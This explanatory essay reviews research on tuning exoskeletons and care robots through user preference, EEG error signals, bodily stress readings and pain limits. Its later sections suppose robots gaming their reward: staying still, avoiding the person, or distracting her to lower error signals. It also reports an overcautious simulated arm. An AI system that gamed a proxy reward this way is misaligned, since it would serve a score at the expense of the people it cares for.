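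The measurement is slow and noisy. Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*, explain that single breaths vary so much that researchers have to average at least one or two minutes of them. The breath also lags behind the muscles, with a time constant of about 42 seconds:

measured cost = new cost + (old cost − new cost) × e^(−t/42)

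Suppose a better setting lowers the wearer's true energy use from 4.0 to 3.6 watts per kilogram. The mask reads 3.75 after 42 seconds and 3.62 after two minutes. With a conventional warm-up, each setting takes four to six minutes to test. Researchers can fit the curve to the first two minutes and extrapolate, but this is somewhat less accurate. In long sessions, the readings may drift as the wearer tires.

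The delay recurs with every combination of settings tested. In a procedure described in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, an algorithm proposes eight combinations of four settings, and the wearer walks for two minutes with each. The algorithm then ranks the combinations by the wearer's energy use and proposes another eight, so each round takes 16 minutes of walking.

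*Bayesian optimisation* needs fewer trials. It fits a smooth curve or surface to all the measurements so far, estimates how uncertain that fit is, and next tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. The predicted energy use at that setting may be low, or it may be very uncertain. Kim and colleagues tested the method on people walking to a metronome without an exoskeleton. It found a near-optimal step rate in about 12 minutes, but it had only that one setting to tune.

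### Whether wearers like what saves energy

If wearers preferred efficient settings, engineers could ask them instead of measuring their breath. Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, tested whether they do, using an air-powered hip exoskeleton on ten people. Each person walked for ten minutes in each of nine conditions: four with extension assistance starting at different points in the stride, four with flexion assistance starting at different points, and one with the device unpowered. They indicated whether they preferred each new condition to the previous one.

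The participants' preferences were not significantly related to metabolic energy use (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten preferred flexion assistance, although the best extension timing reduced energy use by 8.4 per cent on average and the best flexion timing by 6.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that user preference may not be an effective way to tune for energy use.

The paper's figures for each person suggest that the preference for flexion added little to energy use. Four of the ten used the least energy with a flexion setting. With the timing set to each person's best, extension saved 10.3 per cent and flexion 9.7 per cent. A wearer who insisted on flexion would therefore have given up 0.6 percentage points on average, provided the timing suited her.

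*A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* (Young, Gannon and Ferris, 2017) tested two ways of controlling a hip exoskeleton on ten people. Control by the wearer's own muscle signals cut metabolic energy use by 13 per cent. Control that imitated a typical hip torque cut it by 7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. More people preferred the muscle-signal controller, so preference agreed with energy use, but with only two controllers the agreement could easily be chance.

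Schäfer and colleagues let wearers do the whole search. Eleven people who had never used an exoskeleton adjusted the four timings with a thumbstick as they walked on a treadmill, and stopped when they were satisfied. This took 10.9 minutes on average. They typically tried about 30 settings, for roughly 19 seconds each. With their preferred settings they used on average 16.6 per cent less energy than with the device worn but unpowered, and individual savings ranged from 12.2 to 21.6 per cent. Carrying the device also takes energy, so the researchers estimate a smaller average saving, 13.1 per cent, compared with not wearing it.

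The researchers asked participants for a preferred setting that "reduces walking effort" and showed them the torque curve on a monitor, so they were not going by feel alone. The study also did not measure energy use at the setting from which everybody started, which might have saved many of them nearly as much energy as the setting they preferred. On each timing, the starting setting was within 6 per cent of a stride of the average preference, and moving one timing by up to 8 per cent from a person's preferred value made no significant difference to energy use. However, the starting setting can't have been close to everyone's preference, since preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5 per cent of a stride.

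An algorithm can also search for settings based on the wearer's preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, had wearers choose between pairs of settings for a hip exoskeleton. After 20 rounds of tuning six settings, the wearers' metabolic rate was 14.5 to 15.4 per cent lower than in unassisted walking. So there is reasonable evidence that preferred settings save energy, but little that people prefer them for that reason.

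### Savings too small to feel

One explanation for the 2017 result is that wearers cannot feel their energy use. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, tested this on ten people wearing ankle exoskeletons. The assistance changed every two minutes, and each time the wearer judged whether she was exerting herself more than before. Most made about a hundred judgements over several days.

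On average, metabolic energy use had to change by 22.7 per cent before people judged the change correctly three times out of four. Exoskeletons typically save about 9.6 per cent. On the researchers' fitted curve, an average wearer would judge a saving of that size correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure is about 69 per cent for a 16.6 per cent saving, and about 53 per cent for the difference between the best average extension and flexion timings in the 2017 study. Preferences were therefore unlikely to track differences that small.

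Individual detection thresholds ranged widely, from 6.4 to 69.9 per cent. Three of the ten people could detect changes smaller than the typical saving, so some wearers may be able to tune for energy use by feel. People may also respond to differences in energy use that they cannot report. Medrano and colleagues cite experiments in which walkers adopted more efficient gaits for savings of only about 5 per cent. The trials lasted only two minutes, and a saving might be easier to notice over a long walk.

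### A nearly flat curve

Even a wearer who cannot feel her energy use could end up with an efficient setting if many settings save about the same amount of energy. Schäfer and colleagues shifted each of the four timings earlier and later by 4 and 8 per cent of a stride. In 14 of the 16 variations, the energy saving was statistically equivalent to the saving at the preferred setting, within 5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people may prefer settings that still work when the timing is slightly off, but acknowledge that more participants or larger shifts might have revealed a difference.

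The 2017 study found a U-shaped relation between timing and energy use, which seems to contradict this. But the bottom of a U can be nearly flat. The researchers' fitted curve for extension has its best point at 92.2 per cent of the stride, with a saving of 8.8 per cent. Starting the assistance 17.8 per cent of a stride later saved 3.8 per cent. A parabola through these two results is

saving = 8.8 − 0.016 × (shift in per cent of a stride)²

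A shift of 8 per cent then loses only about one percentage point, which neither the wearer nor the 2026 test would probably detect. The comparison is rough because the two devices differ, but the studies are compatible. Near the best timing, wearers can choose a setting for other reasons and use almost no extra energy.

### What wearers choose instead

People seem to have definite preferences about exoskeleton assistance. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, gave 24 people ankle exoskeletons and a touch screen showing a blank grid. The grid's two axes controlled the size and timing of the peak torque, but nobody told the participants this. They took 105 seconds on average to settle on a preference. When they repeated the search, their choices had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton metres in peak torque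 and 1.5 per cent of the stride in timing.

Preferred torques ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton metres and varied much more between people than between one person's attempts. This difference is less clear for timing, because all the preferences were between 54.1 and 59.2 per cent of the stride. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), height and weight had no effect on preferred settings. An engineer could not have worked out these preferences from a body measurement, and the wearers could not have stated them in newton metres. Like the people using the joystick in the finger-pressing experiment, the wearers controlled a machine's force instead of producing the force with their own muscles. However, the study did not measure energy use.

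In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) measured energy use and comfort together in three people. Each person tried 24 settings of a hip exoskeleton, for three minutes each, and rated comfort from 1 to 5. The settings differed in the delay of the assistance and the size of the flexion and extension torques. The algorithm searched for *Pareto-optimal* settings, where neither comfort nor efficiency can improve without the other getting worse.

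All three people found long delays uncomfortable and inefficient, but they differed on torque. Two had never worn the device and were most comfortable with low torque. One of them was most comfortable with the device switched off but walked most efficiently with the flexion torque almost at its maximum. The third, who had used the device before, found high torque both comfortable and efficient.

This is only a suggestion, because it rests on three people, but it could explain why preference and energy use seem to agree in some studies and not in others. The most comfortable and most efficient settings may have similar timing but different amounts of torque, especially for beginners. Schäfer and colleagues fixed the peak torque, so their participants could not express the preference most likely to increase their energy use.

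### What an energy target sacrifices

The newcomer who was most comfortable with the device off would get nearly the maximum flexion torque from an algorithm that minimised only energy use. The algorithm would score very well with assistance that this wearer might refuse to use, which is a mild form of reward hacking. Ingraham says in the university's account that "people won't wear them if they are not enjoyable".

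Adding a second goal helps only if the engineers know how much it matters to the wearer. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* describes a method for older adults that minimises

(time ÷ normal time)² + (energy ÷ normal energy)²

where both time and energy use are compared with walking in ordinary shoes. A setting that cuts energy use by 20 per cent without changing the time scores 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. A setting that cuts both by 10 per cent scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, so the algorithm prefers it. Somebody who is never in a hurry might prefer the first. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how older adults weigh speed against energy use when they walk with exoskeletons.

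Janwani and colleagues first find the range of good compromises, without fixing the weights, so that the wearer can choose among them later. Their sessions took three to four hours, including checks of the results. In pilot tests, people often changed their minds about how comfortable a setting was while they were walking with it.

Comfort alone is also a poor target when the purpose is treatment. Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, studied nine stroke patients who walked with electrical stimulation of the lower leg instead of motors. The patients compared 25 patterns of stimulation for safety, comfort and assistance, and 36 clinicians made the same comparisons from videos. In models fitted to the data, the settings that most improved gait scored poorly on preference, and vice versa.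 The researchers propose maximising preference only among settings that do not worsen chosen measures of gait. This worked in the models, but they have not tested the resulting settings on patients.

### What tuning by feel can miss

A person who tunes by feel can only choose among the settings she tries. Schäfer and colleagues' participants changed one timing at a time in 97.5 per cent of adjustments, although the interface let them change several at once. If two timings must change together to feel right, changing either one alone may feel worse, and she will not find the better combination. On average, each person explored about half the range the group covered, and some changed a timing in only one direction from its starting value.

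Everyone began with the same setting, which may have influenced where they stopped. The table compares this starting setting with the average preference and with averages from three earlier studies that minimised energy use. All values are percentages of the stride.

| Timing | Start | Average preference | Minimum energy in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to extension | 95 | 95.3 | 96 and 92.2 |
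| Extension peak | 25 | 20.0 | 21.1 and 10.2 |
| Switch to flexion | 50 | 44.2 | 38.7 and 32.6 |
| Flexion peak | 70 | 68.1 | 75.3 and 65.9 |

For the switch to flexion, people moved from the starting value towards the energy-saving values but stopped about halfway to the nearer one. They may have stopped searching once the assistance felt good enough, or wanted something other than the lowest energy use. Because the final settings varied so widely, Schäfer and colleagues argue that the starting point had little influence. It could still have shifted the average, though, and they recommend random starting points for future studies of unguided tuning.

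Participants felt less in control when the exoskeleton assisted them, even at a setting they had chosen themselves. They rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the exoskeleton", and their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 with the device unpowered to 0.49 with their preferred assistance. They had walked for only a minute in each condition before rating it, and more experience might raise the second score. The study did not include energy-optimised assistance, so it does not show which tuning method preserves a greater sense of control. The torque was also fixed, so participants could not choose a weaker push to feel more in control.

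Preferences also change with experience. In Ingraham and colleagues' study, beginners chose higher torques as the experiment went on, and experienced users preferred higher torques than beginners did. Energy savings change with experience too. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which further training stopped producing significant gains after about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days. A setting found in a first session, by either method, may therefore soon be out of date.

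Retuning by feel is quicker than measuring energy use again with a mask, although *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that giving preference feedback also tires people easily. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that wearers could first find the range of settings they like, and a short energy optimisation could then refine it. If the energy curve is as flat as their results suggest, refining the timings would save little energy. Being able to adjust the size of the torque, and to choose again as they gain experience, would probably matter more to wearers.

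## Reading disapproval from brain signals

People who tune an exoskeleton by feel need a working hand to use the thumbstick or touch screen. Many people who might want a robot carer cannot work a controller, push the robot's arm or speak. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) point out that most ways of teaching a robot can exclude such people, and propose taking the feedback from the brain instead. This would also suit preferences that people cannot put into words, because they would not have to describe what was wrong or even decide to object.

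### The response to a mistake

An *electroencephalogram*, or EEG, records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. When a person sees a mistake, these voltages change in a characteristic pattern called an *error-related potential*. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, describe its usual form as a dip after about 200 milliseconds, a peak after about 300 and another dip after about 400. Researchers obtain this shape by averaging the responses to many mistakes and subtracting the average response to correct actions. A single response is much harder to recognise, so they train a classifier, known as a *decoder*, to estimate the probability that a short segment of EEG contains an error-related potential.

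Ehrlich and Cheng's participants faced a small humanoid robot in front of a screen. A white square appeared to the left, to the right or above, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. The robot then turned its head towards the square or, in a random 20 or 50 per cent of trials, away from it. Brain-signal decoders trained separately for each of 11 people classified 69.0 per cent of the head turns correctly. When a cursor moved on the screen instead, accuracy was 90.6 per cent. Decoders trained on the cursor and tested on the robot missed about two-thirds of the robot's errors. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against using a decoder for a new task without recalibrating it.

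### From voltage to reward

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these recordings for a very different task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The decoder's output became part of the reward:

brain reward = 1 − estimated probability of an error

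A segment that the decoder rates 90 per cent likely to contain an error earns 0.1, and one that it rates 20 per cent likely earns 0.8. Kim and colleagues added this score to a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. They repeated the training for each of 12 people in the recordings, using a decoder trained only on data from the other 11.

They compared the result with two other rewards. The *sparse* reward included only the success reward and collision penalty. The *dense* reward added points for staying close to an ideal path they had defined. The table gives averages for the last third of training. Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the arm's path.

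| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sparse plus brain signals | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues call the brain-trained arm's performance (0.39) comparable to that of the arm with the dense reward (0.54). That is generous, although results varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. They say the brain-trained arm took longer paths because the aim was to follow the viewer's preferences, such as keeping well clear of obstacles, rather than to find the shortest route, but no viewer had ever seen this arm.

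### Whose mistakes the arm learned from

The EEG recordings came from people who had watched a robot turn its head, years before the simulated arm existed. Kim and colleagues' software replayed the recordings during training, so the meaning of the reward depends on which segment it played at which moment. The paper describes the segments as "time-aligned" but gives no rule for matching them to the arm's actions. A later paper on a similar set-up says the software streamed them "sequentially".

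The reward did not reflect anyone's opinion of the arm, however the software chose the segments. If the software played them in order, the reward dropped whenever a random number generator had made Ehrlich and Cheng's small robot turn its head away from a white square. That was their definition of an error, and it was unrelated to the lemons and cereal boxes in the arm's task. If the software instead picked an error segment each time the arm did something wrong, a programmer must have defined "wrong", perhaps as touching an obstacle. The reward would then be a hand-designed one with noise added by the decoder.

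The results do not show whether the arms improved because of the content of the EEG or because any additional reward can change how a robot explores. A rise from 0.00 to 0.39 would be surprising if the reward had no connection with the arm's behaviour, and Kim and colleagues note that more accurate decoders generally went with better results. But the arms also improved with weak decoders. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but it would also be expected if the content of the EEG did not matter. Running the same training with shuffled EEG segments, or with random numbers in place of EEG, would show how much of the gain came from the brain signals, but neither paper reports such a test.

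Two follow-ups appeared in late 2025. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis, presents the same experiment with the same numbers, so it adds no independent evidence. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested how much the brain signals should count. They also changed the formula, so that a probable error now costs the arm points:

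total reward = task reward + weight × (0.5 − estimated probability of an error)

| Weight of brain signals | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

Success was highest at a weight of 0.3. At 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions but succeeded less often than it did without brain signals, which Kim and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. In the first paper, the results were best at 0.7, the highest weight tried. The two papers used different formulas and lengths of training, so their weights may not be comparable. Either way, an engineer could not use these results to choose a weight for a new robot. The sparse reward alone did better than in the first paper, with a success rate of 0.22 after 250,000 steps, so part of the original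 gap may have come from stopping the training early.

The decoder supplied a probability at each of those 250,000 steps, but Ehrlich and Cheng had recorded only 500 robot trials per person. If each step used one segment, each brain response was replayed about 500 times.

### Viewers who saw the robot they were teaching

Santaniello and colleagues also replayed old recordings, but theirs came from people who had watched or steered the same kind of simulated arm as the one that was learning. Each recording stayed paired with the movement the person had seen or made. The researchers used near-infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain, a slower signal than EEG.

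The researchers trained their decoder on labels based on how close each of the arm's actions came to the choice of a near-optimal policy. They acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participants thought. If a participant disliked an efficient but abrupt movement, their brain signals would still have been labeled "optimal".

Adding the decoded signal to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to adjust the arm's estimates of long-term reward sped up learning, and this gain shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output. That is good evidence that the decoded signal contributed to the faster learning, and the EEG papers lack this kind of check.

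In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021), the viewers themselves decided what counted as an error. Eight people watched a real robot arm move past a wine glass. They held a joystick to keep the arm moving and let go when they expected a collision. The decoder learned each person's brain response from the half-second after the release.

The robot then gave each path a weight of 1 minus the estimated probability of an error. It used inverse reinforcement learning on the weighted paths to infer how much clearance that person wanted. The decoder was right only about 70 per cent of the time when it ran continuously, and once gave weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35 to three similar paths. The method tolerated these inaccuracies because it looked for a route that agreed with the highly weighted paths as a group.

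People corrected 60 of 224 movements before the robot learned from them, and 9 of 336 afterwards. In a harder task with several objects and five new people, corrections fell from 41 of 192 to 24 of 320. The early movements had random settings, and some hit the glass, so any sensible way of avoiding obstacles would have reduced the corrections. The differences between people's learned paths are better evidence of personal preferences. One participant's robot passed closer to the glass than another's, and the learned settings were more like the ones each person had accepted than the ones they had corrected.

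People who can let go of a joystick may not need the EEG, because letting go is already clear feedback. But in another test, participants only watched while somebody else held the joystick, and their brains responded to bad paths in much the same way. The method might therefore work for a person who cannot move, although someone would first have to find out which movements she regards as errors before training her decoder.

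### What surprise leaves out

Fava, Villani and Sabattini, in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, define the signal as a response to an unexpected action. It shows that something surprised the viewer, but not what. If a robot wiping the woman's forearm triggered the response, the cause could be the pressure, the speed, a cold cloth or a missed patch near the elbow. Even if the robot could identify pressure as the cause, the signal would not show whether to press harder or more gently, whereas a push on the robot's arm would at least give a direction.

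Most experiments also use errors that people see. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023) covers errors that people feel through a device worn on the arm, and it mentions only one earlier study of responses to touch. A decoder trained on visible errors might not recognise a person's response to a cloth that presses too hard.

The signal contains some information about the size of an error. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2023), 16 people steered a cursor towards a target while the computer occasionally rotated its direction by up to 60 degrees. The decoder's estimate rose steadily for rotations up to about 30 degrees, then levelled off. It also roughly predicted the smallest rotation each person could notice. So a decoder might distinguish a slight error from a moderate one,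 but not a large error from a very large one. The experiment had a clear correct direction and only one kind of error, so the size of the response was easier to interpret than it would be during a wipe.

False alarms are a further problem for a robot that has to read the signal all day. Suppose that 5 per cent of moments are errors, and that the decoder classifies 80 per cent of both errors and ordinary moments correctly. Out of 1,000 moments:

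- 50 are errors, of which it flags 40
- 950 are not errors, of which it flags 190

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17 per cent, are real. A decoder that never raised an alarm would be 95 per cent accurate, but it would be useless because it would never detect disapproval.

Iwane and colleagues' decoder gave fewer false alarms than this. When it ran continuously in the last session, it detected 67.8 per cent of the rotations that people said they had noticed, and gave a false alarm in about 5.5 per cent of trials where they had noticed none. If errors again occurred in 5 per cent of trials, about 40 per cent of its alarms would be real.

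False alarms matter less for learning than for an emergency stop. If the 80 per cent decoder always outputs 0 or 1, acceptable movements receive an average reward of 0.8 and errors receive 0.2, so a robot could tell them apart after enough repetitions. This works only if the false alarms are random. If the woman blinks whenever the robot's arm passes her face, and the decoder mistakes blinks for errors, the robot will learn to avoid her face whether or not she minds.

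### Skin, heart and comfort

Skin conductance and heart rate are easier to record than EEG because they need only a wristband or a few electrodes. Skin conducts electricity better when the sweat glands are active, which happens when a person is aroused. Stress tends to make the intervals between heartbeats more regular, which reduces *heart rate variability*. But these signals have no fixed relation to comfort. For example, fear, excitement and physical effort can all raise skin conductance.

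A car that relied on these signals could treat effort as discomfort. Twenty-four people drove a route themselves and also rode it with four automated controllers, one of which replayed their own driving. They had stronger skin responses and lower heart rate variability when they drove than when any of the controllers did. If the car took these responses as signs of discomfort, it would rate manual driving as less comfortable than any of the controllers, though steering may just take more effort. The four controllers did not differ significantly in how much discomfort they caused.

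Researchers therefore usually collect people's judgements alongside the readings. Gupta, Shin and colleagues had two four-legged robots walk through a space where people wore heart and skin sensors, and asked each person to rate their stress after every encounter. In a driving simulator, 40 people moved a hand control to report discomfort while an automated car came up behind a slower truck and braked late, leaving a gap of as little as 4.2 metres. Sensors recorded their heart rate, skin conductance, pupils and posture at the same time. Researchers need these ratings to interpret the readings until someone has shown that the readings predict the ratings for that person and situation.

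Beggiato et al. note that driving research has no common definition of comfort, and that existing definitions treat it as subjective and different for each person. A single threshold for a "calm" heart rate is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. The readings are more useful for detecting a change in one person, which the robot could then ask her about.

### Calm readings without comfort

A robot rewarded for calm readings could earn more by doing less. Putting made-up numbers into the formula from Kim and colleagues' second paper shows how. Suppose the decoder registers a still arm as wrong with a probability of 0.2 and a working arm with a probability of 0.4. With a weight of 0.5, the still arm earns 0.15 points per step and the working arm 0.05. Over 1,000 steps that is 150 points against 50, so the robot scores higher by staying still unless finishing the task is worth more than 100 points.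 At a weight of 0.1, that threshold falls to 20 points. A robot carer trained this way might keep away from the woman's arm altogether, because her skin conductance would then indicate that she was calm.

Habituation is harder to detect. A robot that always presses at four newtons may surprise the woman on Monday but not on Friday, even though she would still prefer one newton. As her error response fades, the reward rises, so the learning algorithm reinforces whatever the robot was doing. Ehrlich and Cheng varied how often their robot made mistakes, partly to keep people from getting used to the mistakes.

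Falling readings can also mean that a person really is more comfortable. In preliminary results from a small group, people who assembled parts with a robot arm tended to be more stressed than when they worked alone, but less so as the task became familiar. Their own ratings agreed with their bodily readings, so the calmer readings were probably genuine. Responses can also grow stronger. According to Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors*, people trained with live feedback from their own error signals became more aware of small errors, so the same robot might score worse after the training even if it hadn't changed.

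The robot could also lower the number of error responses by distracting the woman. If it chats or plays music while it wipes, she might pay less attention to her arm and produce fewer error responses to the same pressure. Some people would welcome the distraction, as they do at the dentist's. But if the robot has learned that talking raises its reward more easily than pressing gently does, it has no incentive to press gently.

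Nobody seems to have reported a robot that learned any of these tricks from live bodily signals. The nearest case is the overcautious arm in the test of weights, but no person was watching it, so it shows only what a badly weighted reward can do. Experiments with replayed recordings cannot reveal habituation or distraction, because the robot's actions cannot change a recording.

Iwane et al. (2024) recorded EEG from 37 people in virtual reality while a learning system adjusted how an avatar followed their movements. The system was meant to prevent moments when the avatar no longer felt like their own body. Because people were not supposed to notice the distortion, the absence of a response was close to the goal itself. During a wipe, however, the woman can be unhappy with the pressure without reacting to it.

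Batzianoulis and colleagues' robot also learned from live signals, but it had few ways to weaken the signal without doing what the viewer wanted. It could change only the shape of its path around an obstacle, and it looked for a path like those the viewer had accepted rather than trying anything that might weaken the signal. A general-purpose robot that can talk, wait or leave the room has many more ways to weaken the signal without doing what people want. To find out whether it uses them, researchers would have to keep asking people how comfortable they are and occasionally let them choose between the trained robot and an earlier version.

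## Telling a bathing robot where it hurts

A person who can speak can tell a robot which part of her body hurts and ask it to press less there, which is more than a brain signal can convey. Her complaint has to be turned into numbers before a controller can use it. Safety standards for factory robots already list how much force a robot may exert on each part of the body. A washing robot developed at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute starts from pain limits of this kind and adjusts them when the person complains.

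### Limits written for factories

The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066 (2016), the International Organization for Standardization's specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists limits for 29 places on the body, based on the principle that unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. These limits are higher than a patient might expect. According to *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, the specification allows up to 65 newtons even on the face, the most sensitive area.

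In 2025, ISO moved this material into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the requirements for collaborative robots among the changes to Part 1, and the consultancy IBF Solutions reports that Part 2 contains limit values for contact. But the scope of Part 2 excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people and robots that provide a service to a person (ISO, 2025), and all three exclusions apply to a robot that washes somebody in bed.

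ISO 13482 is the standard for personal care robots. When it was published, ISO (2014) warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts. ISO lists a replacement as a final draft in the approval phase. Meanwhile, researchers who build care robots take their numbers from experiments on factory safety.

### Pressing until it hurts

The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 for blunt contact were provisional estimates from earlier literature. To replace them, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues tested 112 working-age adults at 28 places on the body in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022).

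To test slow pressure, the team secured the body part against a support. An operator turned a crank that pushed a foam disc, 30 millimetres across, into the skin at one millimetre per second. When the pressure began to feel slightly painful, the participant pressed a switch and the disc sprang back. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles in advance. To test impacts, the team swung a pendulum into the same places, slightly faster each time, until the participant said that it hurt.

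People differed widely. On the forearm muscle, pain from the disc began at 83 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 45. Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each place. For slow pressure on the forearm muscle, in a group that is 70 per cent male, the curve is

share of people in pain = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln *F* − 4.315) / 0.26))

where *F* is the force in newtons. The proposed limit is the force at which this share reaches 75 per cent, or about 100 newtons. So when a robot reaches the limit, three in four people already feel pain. The researchers chose 75 per cent because ISO/TS 15066 uses the same figure for some of its pressure limits.

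This may be acceptable for a rare accident in a factory, since bruising and swelling seem to start at about three times the force that causes pain. Behrens and colleagues ask whether pain limits are too conservative, because they force robots to work slowly. Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy young men for *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also hoping to improve on limits they consider extremely restrictive. Both teams had in mind workers who might occasionally bump into a machine, but a person who needs help with washing feels the robot's touch every day.

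### Why a pain limit is not a comfort threshold

Both teams trained their participants to recognise when pressure turns into pain, and Behrens and colleagues also taught theirs to tell pain from discomfort. The experiments therefore did not measure how comfort varies at forces too low to cause pain. According to the forearm curve, practically nobody feels pain at one newton or at four, so a limit of 100 newtons gives no reason to choose one of these forces over the other.

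Washing someone also differs from the experiment in ways that affect how a given force feels. The force sensor behind the disc measured only straight pressure, so the results do not show how much a cloth can drag on the skin before it hurts. Contact size matters too, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, notes that a gripper or tool can reduce the contact area. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) later tested contact bodies of three sizes and distinguished skin pain from pain in deeper tissue.

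Behrens and colleagues excluded anyone from their study whose health could have caused complications or biased the results, but many people who need help with washing have fragile skin, stiff joints or reduced sensation. Someone with reduced sensation may not feel pain in time to complain.

### An arm that touches several places at once

A robot bathing a person in bed has to stretch across her to reach her far side. While its hand wipes her upper arm, its elbow may press on her stomach and its forearm on her shoulder. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot for this situation, with touch sensors along its arm. Relieving one place can make another worse. If the robot lifts its elbow off her stomach, for example, it may lean harder on her shoulder.

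The controller has one goal for the task and one for each body part the robot is touching. The task goal is to keep the hand close to a path that somebody recorded earlier by steering the robot remotely. The goal for a body part is to reduce

excess force = max(0, force − comfort threshold)

to zero. Every force below the threshold counts as equally good, so if the threshold is 70 newtons, the controller has no reason to prefer one newton to 69.

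The robots that learn from pushes give each goal a weight, so a large improvement in one can make up for a small loss in another. Madan and colleagues use a strict order instead. The controller calculates the joint torques that would serve the top goal. It then calculates the torques for the next goal and removes any part that would disturb the top one, and continues down the list:

total torque = T₁ + N₂T₂ + N₃T₃ + …

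Each T is the torque for one goal, and each N is a filter that removes interference with the goals above it.

The order of the robot's goals determines which ones it gives up when it cannot meet them all. Suppose the arm has seven joints and therefore seven independent ways to move. Holding the sponge at an exact position and angle uses six of them. If that goal comes first, the robot can still swing its elbow, which may relieve the stomach or the shoulder but perhaps not both. If relieving the stomach comes first, the robot does so even if the sponge has to leave the skin.

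### Learning the order

Seven body parts can be put in 5,040 different orders, far too many to try on a person. Madan and colleagues use a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that observes a situation, chooses an option, receives a reward and improves its predictions. A common version called LinUCB gives each option a score:

score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty of the prediction

The fixed number α sets how strongly the algorithm favours options it has little data on. For example, suppose it predicts a reward of 0.5 for ranking the stomach first and adds 0.1 for uncertainty. For the shoulder it predicts 0.4 and adds 0.3. It ranks the shoulder first, by 0.7 to 0.6, although the stomach has the higher predicted reward. This is a sensible way to learn, but it is unpleasant for a person whose stomach the robot is washing.

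LinUCB normally picks a single option. The new version, LinUCB-Rank, fills the list one place at a time. After choosing a body part for first place, it scores the remaining parts for second place, taking into account the parts already ranked, because each goal leaves less freedom for the goals below it. The algorithm's predictions also depend on the force on each body part and the hand's distance from its path.

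Madan and colleagues first tested LinUCB-Rank on a simulated arm with two to four spheres pressing against it, each representing a body part. As the number of spheres grew, LinUCB-Rank needed less feedback than a simpler version that scored each part separately and sorted the scores. With only two spheres, the simpler version did about as well. In a simulated bed bath with seven body regions, LinUCB-Rank exceeded the comfort thresholds significantly less often than either a fixed order or a rule that reorders body parts by how far the force exceeds their thresholds. The fixed order could finish sooner, but it was less comfortable.

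### What the robot does with a complaint

The person being washed corrects the robot by talking to it. The software reduces each comment to a body part and one of four changes: a large decrease, a small decrease, a small increase or a large increase. "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a small decrease at the abdomen, which the software stores as

(abdomen, [0, 1, 0, 0])

The robot then lowers its threshold for the abdomen. LinUCB-Rank also receives a higher reward when its order of body parts agrees with the complaint. But a person may say that her stomach hurts because it is under the most pressure at that moment, not because it matters more than her shoulder. Her complaint is therefore better evidence for a lower threshold than for a new order.

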